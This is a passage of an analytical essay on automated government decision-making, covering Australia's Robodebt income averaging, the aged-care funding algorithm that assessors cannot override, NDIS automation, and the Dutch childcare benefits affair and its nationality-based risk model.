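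An officer with Dana's file would have seen that her claim began when her job ended, or learned it from the employer. Under Robodebt, the department treated the employer's figure as sufficient unless the recipient disproved it. Once the online system was in full operation in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files officers had reviewed in a year.

Under the old procedure, a debt arose only if an officer acted, but under the new one it arose if the recipient did nothing. The department had in effect handed the officer's job of checking to the recipient, who had no power to demand records from an employer and often did not know there was anything to check.

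The projected savings depended on this change. The department had found 866,857 possible overpayments in three financial years, and officers would have needed about 43 years to review them at the old rate. The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. That estimate was based on treating hundreds of thousands of mismatches as debts. But a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and the Royal Commission thought the officers' earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money.

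### Payslips from five years ago

The department asked people to account for earnings from as much as five years earlier. When the scheme began, the department's website told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online.

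Many people never saw the letter, because the department sent it to old postal addresses or to online accounts that former welfare recipients no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department, so it could have expected to use averaged earnings for most of the people it wrote to.

Replying could be just as risky. The letter told people to confirm the information online, where Dana would have seen her employer's name and the correct figure for the year, A$26,000. Nobody had warned her that if she confirmed it, the software would average it. The user who named Tom as Nadia's father made a similar mistake, by truthfully answering a question without knowing its legal effect. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices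 did not explain the calculation, so people could not find the error.

The consequences were public within months. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, told the minister in a letter that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. Newspapers reported on people who first heard of their debt from a collector, and on a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. Ministers instead insisted that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system had not changed.

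### Who knew about the law

Another department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy. When Human Services first suggested the scheme in late 2014, Social Services consulted its in-house lawyers. They replied that the law required using actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, officials told the two responsible ministers, Marise Payne and Scott Morrison, in writing that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison signed the document on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to the law.

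By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It left out averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed that the plan had changed so much in under two weeks. It also pointed out that a lawful version would have required Parliament to change, retrospectively, the basis on which people had received their benefits years before. A bill to do that would have met opposition. Officials had written advice that they needed legislation, but by claiming otherwise they kept the question away from Parliament.

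The developers also made mistakes. The software sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, and when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it counted the same wages twice. Nobody had tested the screens on users before the launch. But averaging was not a bug, because the code did what officials had ordered. Better programming would have fixed the duplicated wages but not Dana's debt, which came from averaging. Averaging does not fit the usual idea of a design fault either, since the lawyers had pointed out the problem before anyone built the system. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) therefore look for the remedy in a culture of ethics and systems of accountability within institutions.

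The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had a chance to intervene in 2017. Social Services gave him new in-house advice that the department could use averaging "as a last resort", but the advice cited no statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials gave him the 2014 document and an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. In his April 2017 report, he did not question whether averaging was lawful, and he concluded that the system's business rules accurately captured the legal requirements. For the next two years, ministers cited that report as proof that the scheme was lawful. He had doubts again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him to leave them out of his next report.

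The Royal Commission later recommended that heads of departments have a legal duty to ensure their staff help the Ombudsman as best they can. It also recommended publishing business rules so that independent experts can examine them. Publication has merit, but it would not have been enough in this case, because the Ombudsman examined the rules and approved them, and welfare groups and academics had already identified the flaw without an official copy.

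### Why the tribunal's rulings changed so little

A recipient could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review a debt. Several of its members ruled, as the Ombudsman had not, that an average could not by itself prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, or that they owed anything. The members set the debts aside, but the department kept averaging incomes.

Like the appeals officer in the invented town, the tribunal reviewed one debt at a time. After each loss, Human Services gathered other evidence about that person's income, as the tribunal had ordered, but otherwise ignored the tribunal's reasoning, so the decision did not help people who had not appealed. Few were likely to appeal, because it required confidence and some understanding of a calculation that the department's documents did not explain.

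The law required the secretary of Social Services to apply government policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. Under the two departments' arrangements, Human Services should have referred to Social Services any rulings that raised an important legal question. Social Services could then have considered an appeal to the tribunal's higher tier. An appeal would have risked a defeat that was harder to ignore. Human Services disagreed with the rulings but did not refer them. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, so each new applicant had to make the argument again, usually without knowing that others had won with it.

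One ruling did reach Social Services, in mid-2018. The tribunal member had relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the same tribunal. The department asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice, and in August the firm sent a draft advising that the department could not determine benefits by averaging tax data. The department did not have the draft finalised or act on it, and the scheme continued for another 15 months.

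Sileno's intervention points would address part of this problem, since software could have flagged every debt that rested on the same reasoning as one the tribunal had set aside. But someone with authority would still have had to stop the averaging, and the officials who had that authority wanted the scheme to continue. The Royal Commission recommended a system for bringing important rulings to the attention of senior officials, and asked the tribunal's successor to publish significant first-instance decisions. Publication matters more, because opposing lawyers will use a ruling they can read, even if senior officials ignore it.

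### Amato

Two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Madeleine Masterton's, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish a debt for someone with irregular earnings. The department recalculated her debt from other evidence rather than defend averaging and obtain a ruling. The new figure was zero, and the department hoped this would end the case. It had handled its defeats in the tribunal in much the same way, correcting the individual debt but keeping the averaging rule.

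In September, however, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, gave essentially the same advice as the government lawyers. The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato. As part of the settlement, the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaged data alone. The court's declaration is often credited with ending Robodebt, but because the case settled, the judge never had to hear a full defence of averaging. The government changed its position because it faced the prospect of losing in a court whose ruling it could not confine to one person.

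### How much to blame the automation

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm". The inquiry also criticised the system as rigid because, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports, the coded rules would stay in place until a person changed them.

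The history in the inquiry's overview complicates this conclusion. In 2015, before the online system existed, staff ran a manual version of the scheme that relied on tax data when a recipient failed to respond. Later, when the online system worked so badly that people could not use it, the department brought in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, but averaging continued. Human Services had therefore removed the duty to find out what somebody had earned before claiming money from them, and employing more people did not restore it. Automation made the harm far greater by letting the department apply the unlawful rule to 20,000 people a week, but a clerk following the same instructions would have sent Dana the same bill.

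### Who paid and who answered

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose a class action over the money it had collected. The government then announced refunds. It paid back A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion, slightly more than the package was supposed to save.

Compensation took longer, and some people will receive it more than a decade after the letter that caused the harm. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the first class-action settlement, of June 2021, in which the government also consented to declarations that some of its decisions had not been validly made. The claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, appealed against that settlement in September 2024. A year later, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* announced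 an agreement to pay another A$475 million, which she said would be the largest class-action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The money is in addition to the earlier payments and refunds. Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

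Holding individuals responsible was harder. The inquiry found dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and in a sealed chapter it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a newly created federal body. In June 2024 the commission declined to investigate, explaining that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not itself impose a sanction. The IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reproduces its statement. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the referrals and decided that an investigation was in the public interest, according to the Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

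The results came out on 11 March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The commission found that Mark Withnell, a former general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer either to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to its investigators were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

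The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) cleared four of the six people it investigated, including Morrison, who had become prime minister in 2018. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* reports that the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, claims that the result clears him of the royal commission's allegation that he misled Cabinet. The NACC had a narrower task than the royal commission, since it had to decide whether six people's conduct on particular occasions was corrupt under one Act. Its finding against Withnell gives Morrison's argument some support, because it shows that at least one official was misleading others as they prepared the proposal. But it does not explain why Morrison, who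 as minister had signed a document about the need for legislation, did not ask what had happened to the legislation.

Officials knew that averaging was legally doubtful and had the power to stop it, so Robodebt was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. Each department could still cite someone else's assurance, such as the 2017 advice or the Ombudsman's report, and taxpayers paid for most of the consequences.

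### A general law, not yet written

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automation in public services. It said people affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of how the process works. It also asked the government to consider giving some body the power to audit such systems. In November 2023, the government accepted the recommendation on the framework, according to iTnews's *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, but this committed it only to considering one.

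Nearly three years later the framework is still in development. The iTnews article *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government put the Attorney-General in charge of that work in July 2026, as one of five priorities for AI safety. Pressure had been growing for other reasons, including complaints about an aged-care assessment tool whose results assessors could not override.

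Meanwhile, Parliament was allowing more automation in disability support. A bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme allows computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion or making a judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner quoted by iTnews, objected that the bill needed much better safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions and would make automated decisions harder to review. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that the bill passed in August.

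Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026. Wright (2026), in *No more Robodebt*, describes it as requiring transparency, human oversight and rights of review. According to a machine-written summary on OPAX, a website that tracks bills, agencies would also have to assess risks and explain decisions to the people affected and, with some exceptions, could not automate discretionary judgements (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). OPAX records no vote on the bill. Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support.

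The bill would also prohibit unlawful automation, but this would have added little in 2015, since averaging was already unlawful. The duty to explain would have helped more. If Dana's notice had listed earnings of A$1,000 for a fortnight when she had no job, she could have seen the mistake and disputed it. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks the reforms so far protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper structural causes. He thinks they might also deal with some systemic harms, though nobody has tested this.

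For now, it is often impossible to find out whether an agency automates its decisions. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that legislation allows to automate decisions, and it published the results in January 2026. According to the OAIC's *ICON alert edition 23*, four agencies disclosed, in the information they must publish under freedom-of-information law, that they used automated decision-making. Two others probably used it, judging by outside sources, but had not disclosed it. The office could not tell whether the other 17 used it. Some of them may have nothing to disclose, but a person who doubts a decision by one of these agencies has no easy way to learn whether an official looked at the case.

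A new duty under privacy law takes effect on 10 December 2026 for federal agencies and many businesses. The Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) explains that an organisation's privacy policy must then describe the kinds of personal information its programs use and the kinds of significant decisions they make or substantially inform. Dana could have learned from such a policy that a program used her tax data to raise debts, but the department would not have had to show her that it had divided her wages by 26.

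## Australia's aged-care assessments, where the assessor cannot override the result

Australia's Support at Home programme helps older people pay for services such as cleaning, meals and gardening so that they can put off or avoid moving into a nursing home. A trained assessor still interviews each applicant, whereas Robodebt removed the human from the process. Since 1 November 2025, however, two algorithms have set how much funding each applicant gets and how urgently, and the assessor can no longer change either result.

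### From an interview to a funding level

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing runs the programme but pays outside organisations to do the interviews. ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office, puts their five-year contracts at A$1.5 billion. An assessment goes like this:

1. The assessor asks about the applicant's physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs, and enters the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT).
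2. One algorithm converts answers into one of eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year.
3. A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits.
4. The assessor prepares a support plan and approves certain services, within the limits the algorithms have set.
5. An applicant who disagrees can ask for a review.

About a quarter of applicants are interviewed by phone and never meet their assessor, according to Weisenberger (2026) in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*. The assessment tool has 622 questions, but Kathy Eagar, a professor who studies aged care, says the algorithm uses only a fifth of them. An assessor can therefore record something important about a person correctly without affecting the funding.

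The audit office describes the algorithm as rules-based, so people wrote the rules that convert answers into levels. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* (April 2026) says such rules should ideally come from research that assesses a large number of people, records what care they needed, and checks whether those who received it did well. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with given answers would need, and experts disagree. The tool also combines 11 separate questionnaires, each with its own error rate, and the errors compound.

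In August 2026, Eagar gave a Senate inquiry the example of two people whose needs are identical except for one point on the algorithm's functional score. One gets level 5, about A$41,000 a year, and the other gets level 8, about A$80,000. Any system of levels will leave someone just short of a cut-off, but that person would normally land one level lower, not three. An assessor who had met both applicants could see that they needed similar help but could not change either result.

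### Why the assessor's opinion has no legal effect

The Aged Care Act 2024 separates the needs assessment from the approval of services and from the "classification" that sets the funding level (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). Under an amending Act, a person can access a funded service only if a classification decision is in effect, except in specialist programmes (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). Funding therefore depends on the classification, not on the assessor's opinion of it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to substitute their own decision.

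The government deliberately removed an existing power to override the allocation manually, against expert advice, according to the *Hindustan Times* article. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Officials told a Senate hearing that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates before the override was removed, the Aged Care Guide reports. A petition on Change.org, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that released emails show the department warning the aged care minister, Sam Rae, about the missing power three days before the launch. A campaign page is a weak source, but if the claim is true, the minister knew before the launch that assessors could not override the result.

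Robodebt's income averaging contradicted the statute, so the prospect of a court ruling was enough to end it. On the Ombudsman's reading, aged-care law itself stops assessors from overriding the result, and a judge cannot give them a power that Parliament withheld. A judge could still decide whether a particular classification followed the rules.

### What the Ombudsman found

Anderson announced his investigation in April 2026 and published a 104-page report, *Automation and Oversight in Aged Care*, on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as writing that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal framework and perhaps still did not. He added that a reasonable person would not be confident that the system was fair and consistent.

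EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that public information did not adequately explain how the answers in an assessment determine its result. Anderson found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations, one on explanations, routes to review and published business rules, and the other on a body to audit automated decisions. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before his report. He welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment's result. Reproducibility is a better test than publication alone, which would not have stopped Robodebt. An expert who can run the rules on a real applicant's case can find both bad rules and places where the program departs from them.

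The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 completed assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, relaying *The Guardian*, adds that there was no meaningful consultation on the current model. This probably explains why the department can cite thousands of trials while the *Aged Care Guide* reports that nobody trialled the algorithm before launch. The 2023 trials tested the questions, which can be good even if the formula applied to the answers is bad.

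He also criticised the department's supervision of assessors. It had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts or checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. Two former assessors had already described corner-cutting, poor training and unrealistic workloads in *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026). The department also made too little use of complaints to detect faults, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026).

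Anderson made ten recommendations. The main one is to change the law so that assessment delegates, who make decisions on the department's behalf, can replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also called for an independent clinical evaluation of the algorithm, a comprehensive review of the legislation and rules behind it, clearer explanations of how to seek review, and stronger audits.

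The Ombudsman's findings concern how the department built, explained and supervised the system, and they give good reason to doubt the algorithm's results. *Orange City Life* reports the Ombudsman as saying that many outcomes were inappropriate, but his investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong.

### Complaints and reviews

One family told the Ombudsman about a mother with a progressive neurological disease. The system assigned her a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. When someone's condition is getting worse, an assessment can be out of date by the time help arrives. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, claims to have over 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite. These cases don't show how often the system is wrong, because people with acceptable results have no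 reason to report them.

The statistics on formal reviews are not much more help. About 800 people had requested a review by April 2026. Weisenberger, writing in November, gives a total of 834, nearly five times the previous year's rate, but her figure is so close to April's that it may be several months old. She also reports that only 13 per cent of completed reviews changed the result, and concludes that the algorithm's refusals almost always stand.

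The *Aged Care Guide* gives figures from around the middle of the year that point the other way:

| Outcome of review request | Number |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers therefore changed 24 per cent of the 541 decisions in the table. Excluding withdrawn and invalid requests, they changed 59 per cent of the decisions they either upheld or altered. The 13 per cent figure may come from an earlier date or a different way of counting, but it cannot describe the same set of cases. Even the 59 per cent figure does not estimate how often the algorithm errs, because people choose whether to ask for a review. The counts also do not separate cases where an assessor entered a wrong answer from cases where the algorithm produced a poor result from correct answers, and these problems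 call for different remedies.

### The government's case and its concessions

The department argues that a standard method shares out limited aged-care money consistently and fairly. This concern is reasonable, because if assessors can set the level themselves, a person's funding may depend on who handles the case, as it did at the old Dutch student-grants office. A published rule also lets critics examine every applicant's treatment at once, which nobody can do with thousands of private judgments. But consistency is only worth having if the rule takes account of the needs that matter. The same algorithm gave Eagar's two applicants very different funding.

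When results look wrong, the department has pointed to the answers that assessors entered. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* objects that the department forbids assessors to correct mistakes and then holds them responsible. The department may be right about some cases, given what the Ombudsman found about assessors' qualifications. But an assessor who enters true answers, sees an unsuitable result and then receives the complaint is in Elish's moral crumple zone.

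By July, the government had conceded that there had to be a way to correct some results, and it announced that assessors could refer erroneous decisions to the department. The Ombudsman doubted that this was enough. After his report, the ministers acknowledged that the system "isn't always getting it right". The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms should report to Parliament in the first half of that year. The department only "noted" the recommendation to change the law, and cited its narrower procedure for complex cases.

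Under a referral procedure, an assessor who believes a result is wrong has to persuade someone who has not met the applicant, and the result stands in the meantime. With an override, the assessor who interviewed the applicant could change the result before it took effect. The difference matters most to applicants whose condition is deteriorating.

### The override bill

In 2026 Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill subtitled "Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments". According to HelloCare (2026), it would let a qualified assessor change a result, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since November 2025 the right to seek reassessment. *Aged Care Insite* says the new power covers cases where the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. If assessors could only raise results, they could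 correct those that gave people too little help but not those that gave too much, and total costs would rise.

The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock had jointly sponsored it. The opposition MP Andrew Wallace says in *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments* that One Nation also supported it and the governing Labor party voted against it. The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In late October, the Change.org petition was accusing the government of blocking it.

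In November, a Senate committee examining Support at Home made 19 recommendations in an interim report, including an immediate change in the law to allow overrides at the point of assessment. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that senators believe the algorithms often underassess people's needs. When Parliament finished its sittings for 2026, the committee was still asking for the change and the bill had passed only one chamber, so assessors will start 2027 without an override.

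### Letting a computer exercise judgment

Disability support is also moving toward automated decisions, but by a different legal route. In aged care, fixed rules have replaced the assessor's discretion. The bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), passed in August, keeps decisions that call for judgment ("evaluative determinations") and allows a computer to make them. These decisions are harder to review than the aged-care tool's results, which can be checked against the rule. Where the law calls for judgment, several answers may be acceptable, and the affected person needs to know why the decision-maker chose one of them.

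The case for automation is again that it would be more consistent, efficient and fair than fallible officials. Ed Santow objected that the bill lacked safeguards and would make decisions harder to challenge, an objection that applies even if computers judge as well as people. The independent MP Andrew Wilkie had raised a more practical objection when the plans became public, in *A statement on NDIS plan automation* (2025). He wanted complex circumstances and medical evidence to count, with strong and timely review, and said his office was already hearing of similar changes going wrong in aged care.

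Weisenberger writes that assessors also cannot change the result of I-CAN, the disability scheme's assessment tool. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, told her that both tools fall outside its remit because they determine eligibility for funding, not clinical outcomes. That may be correct in law, but it means neither tool gets the safety check that a medical device would get before use.

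### What an override would cure

Suppose an applicant, Joan, is 83, lives alone and often falls at night, and the algorithm gives her a low funding level. Whether it would help to let the assessor override that result depends on why the algorithm produced it.

Joan may have told an assessor over the phone, out of pride, that she manages perfectly well. The assessor believes her, enters the answer, and sees nothing wrong with the result. The power to override is useless here, because the assessor is relying on the same false information that was entered into the algorithm. A home visit or a better-trained assessor might help. An assessor without the required qualifications could even override a sound result with a worse one.

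Alternatively, the assessor may have visited, seen the bruises and recorded the falls correctly, but under questions that do not affect the score. An override is meant for this case, because the assessor knows something relevant that the rule leaves out and could act on it before Joan spends months without enough help. The assessor would still need the time and confidence to disagree with the calculated result, and research on judges who use risk scores gives mixed evidence on whether such disagreement improves decisions. Requiring written reasons for each override and regularly comparing assessors' decisions would at least show whether Joan's funding depended on which assessor she had.

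Even if Joan gets the right level, she may have to wait. On 30 June 2026, over 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help already approved for them. An assessor who raises Joan's priority moves her ahead of others, and if the money is fixed, somebody else waits longer. Politicians disagree about how fixed it is. An MP told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and cited Ageing Australia's estimate that providers could have served 30,000 more people. Rae blamed the providers' limited capacity and said Labor had roughly doubled the aged-care budget, to A$44 billion. Letting assessors override the result would not add carers or money, but honest assessments would show how short the programme is of both.

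If the senators are right that the algorithms frequently underassess people, correcting cases like Joan's one at a time would also be a poor remedy. In Robodebt, the tribunal set aside one debt after another while the department kept averaging incomes. Assessors' overrides would do more good if the department counted them, looked for the answers that kept producing low results, and changed the scoring rule for everyone, including applicants whose assessors hadn't noticed a problem.

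## The Dutch childcare benefits affair, where lawmakers and judges kept a harsh rule

In the Netherlands, parents who could not account for part of a year's childcare costs had to repay the benefit for the whole year, which drove families into debt. The country's highest general administrative court upheld this rule from 2011 until October 2019. Its judges later admitted that they could have softened it. Australia's aged-care assessors, by contrast, have no legal authority to change a funding result.

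The Dutch call what followed the *toeslagenaffaire*, or benefits affair. The tax authority scored applications with a model that took nationality into account, which is why many accounts treat the affair as a scandal about an algorithm. The model influenced whom officials examined, but the amount a parent then had to repay depended on a statute and on how officials and judges interpreted it.

### Paid in advance, reclaimed in full

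Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. The share runs from a third for families with high incomes to 96 per cent for some with low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority's benefits office pays an advance and works out the final entitlement after the year ends. It had to pay within eight weeks, usually before anyone could check the claim. A July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, attributes paying before checking to a political choice and adds that it left the scheme open to abuse.

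Parents had to pay the part of the bill that the benefit didn't cover, and be able to prove that they had. Suppose Elif, a mother in Rotterdam with a Turkish passport, has a childcare bill of €10,000 in 2013 and is entitled to a benefit covering 90 per cent of it. The benefits office pays €9,000 straight to the nursery, as it usually did from 2012, and Elif owes the other €1,000. When an official checks her file, Elif can prove that she paid €500 and says she paid the other €500 in cash.

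```
costs she can prove            9,000 + 500     = 9,500
benefit on those costs         9,500 x 0.90    = 8,550
proportionate repayment        9,000 - 8,550   =   450
all-or-nothing repayment                         9,000
```

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent who could not prove that they had paid the year's costs in full was entitled to nothing. Elif therefore owes €9,000, although the money went straight to the nursery. The rule left poorer families with larger debts because they had received larger benefits. A well-off parent with the same bill and the same missing €500 would have received, and therefore owed, only about €3,300.

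Parents could also receive demands for several years at once, adding up to tens of thousands of euros, because the benefits office mostly paid out without systematic checks until 2009. If an official had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, the office automatically added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Amnesty reports that nobody verified the second label, and that it barred the parent from repaying in instalments. Elif's debt of €9,000 is over the threshold, but a debt of €450 would be far below it.

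### A law without a hardship clause

The Childcare Act of 2004 and a general act on income-dependent benefits, known as the Awir, governed the benefit. They required parents to contribute to childcare costs and to account for the money, but the Childcare Act did not specify what should happen to a parent who could account for only some of it. *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Raad van State's review of its own case law, treats this gap as the point where interpretation had to begin.

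One division of the Raad van State, or Council of State, advises the government on bills, and another is the administrative court that heard the parents' final appeals. When the Awir was still a bill, the advisory division warned that an agency paying benefits on such a scale needed a hardship clause, a provision that lets officials depart from a rule when the result would be unfair. The government did not follow the advice, and the House of Representatives voted down amendments to add one. Years later, the court cited the deliberate omission as a reason for reading the law strictly.

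In 2013 the public learned that a criminal gang had been bringing people from Bulgaria, registering them at Dutch addresses, claiming benefits in their names and sending them home with a little cash. Members of the House repeatedly told the responsible minister that enforcement was too lax, and in 2014 the House rejected a motion to investigate how harsh the repayment demands were and to ease them somewhat. The tax authority also had to show that its new anti-fraud methods paid for themselves. Amnesty points out that this gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

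Some officials saw the problem early. A government advisory committee later found that staff in the benefits office had concluded by 2013 that reclaiming a whole year's benefit over the smallest shortfall was disproportionate, but their plan to change the practice failed. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal coordinator there, wrote a highly critical memo after the office lost a group of cases in court. The office did not act on it. Palmen became state secretary for compensating the victims in December 2024.

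### How the benefits office chose whom to examine

The benefits office adopted its "risk classification model" in 2013. Developers built it by comparing past applications that officials had classified as correct or incorrect, and it included a self-learning algorithm that could adjust how it worked without new programming. Each of several dozen risk factors could add points to an application's risk score, and some added more than others. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant for review and stopped the parents' payments in the meantime.

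That civil servant could label the application fraudulent but did not learn why the model had picked it out, which made the score hard to dispute. An official who saw only a high score might reasonably assume that something in Elif's file was wrong. If the official had known that the file stood out because of her passport, they could have discounted the score.

One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Elif's application would have scored higher than an identical one from a Dutch neighbour, and near the cut-off that difference could have led an official to examine hers and not the neighbour's. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejects this. Scoring people on whether they are Dutch sorts them by nationality, even if the model treats Turks and Ghanaians alike.

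The benefits office could lawfully check nationality in some cases, because a foreigner's entitlement depends on lawful residence, and the grounds for residence depend partly on nationality. But the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the office had broken the law in three ways. It kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which it did not need. It also used nationality in the risk model, although less intrusive data would have been enough, and to search for organised fraud. The regulator found these last two uses discriminatory as well as unlawful, because neither had an objective justification.

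The regulator took a long time to get this far, partly because the tax authority misinformed it. In July 2017 the tax authority wrote that it held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select applicants for checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that these statements were incorrect or incomplete.

Officials also chose people to investigate without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Amnesty also reports that civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". A special team set up in 2013 looked for organised abuse by intermediaries. Its eleventh investigation covered parents who had used Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The benefits office abruptly stopped their payments. In 2017, the National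 Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of 232 of these families.

The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the misuse of nationality data (Computable) in a decision dated 25 November 2021 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). The state secretary had already endorsed the regulator's conclusions, according to a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). In April 2022 the regulator imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over a blacklist on which the tax authority had recorded signs of possible fraud, and both fines were paid with public money.

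### Why the judges held on

Between 2008 and 2020 the Raad van State decided 1,591 childcare benefit cases. In about 1,000 of them, the benefits office had cut the benefit to zero. In the first of these cases, in 2011 and 2012, the parents could prove no payments, or almost none. One family could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. Some parents had given their login details to people who cheated them by claiming benefits in their names. The judges accepted the benefits office's strict reading, which they thought suited cases of fraud and a complete lack of proof.

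From late 2012, judges began to see parents who could prove much of what they had paid, but applied the same reading of the law. From 2015, the unproven amounts became even smaller. In a January 2018 ruling that later publications cited as an example, a parent who could not account for €190 had to repay thousands of euros.

Meanwhile, the district court in Rotterdam had been ruling that repayment should be proportionate, so Elif might have won there and lost on appeal. The court explained its view in a letter, which judges from both levels discussed at an informal meeting in February 2014. The Raad van State kept to its position without addressing Rotterdam's arguments in its rulings, and it never replied to the letter.

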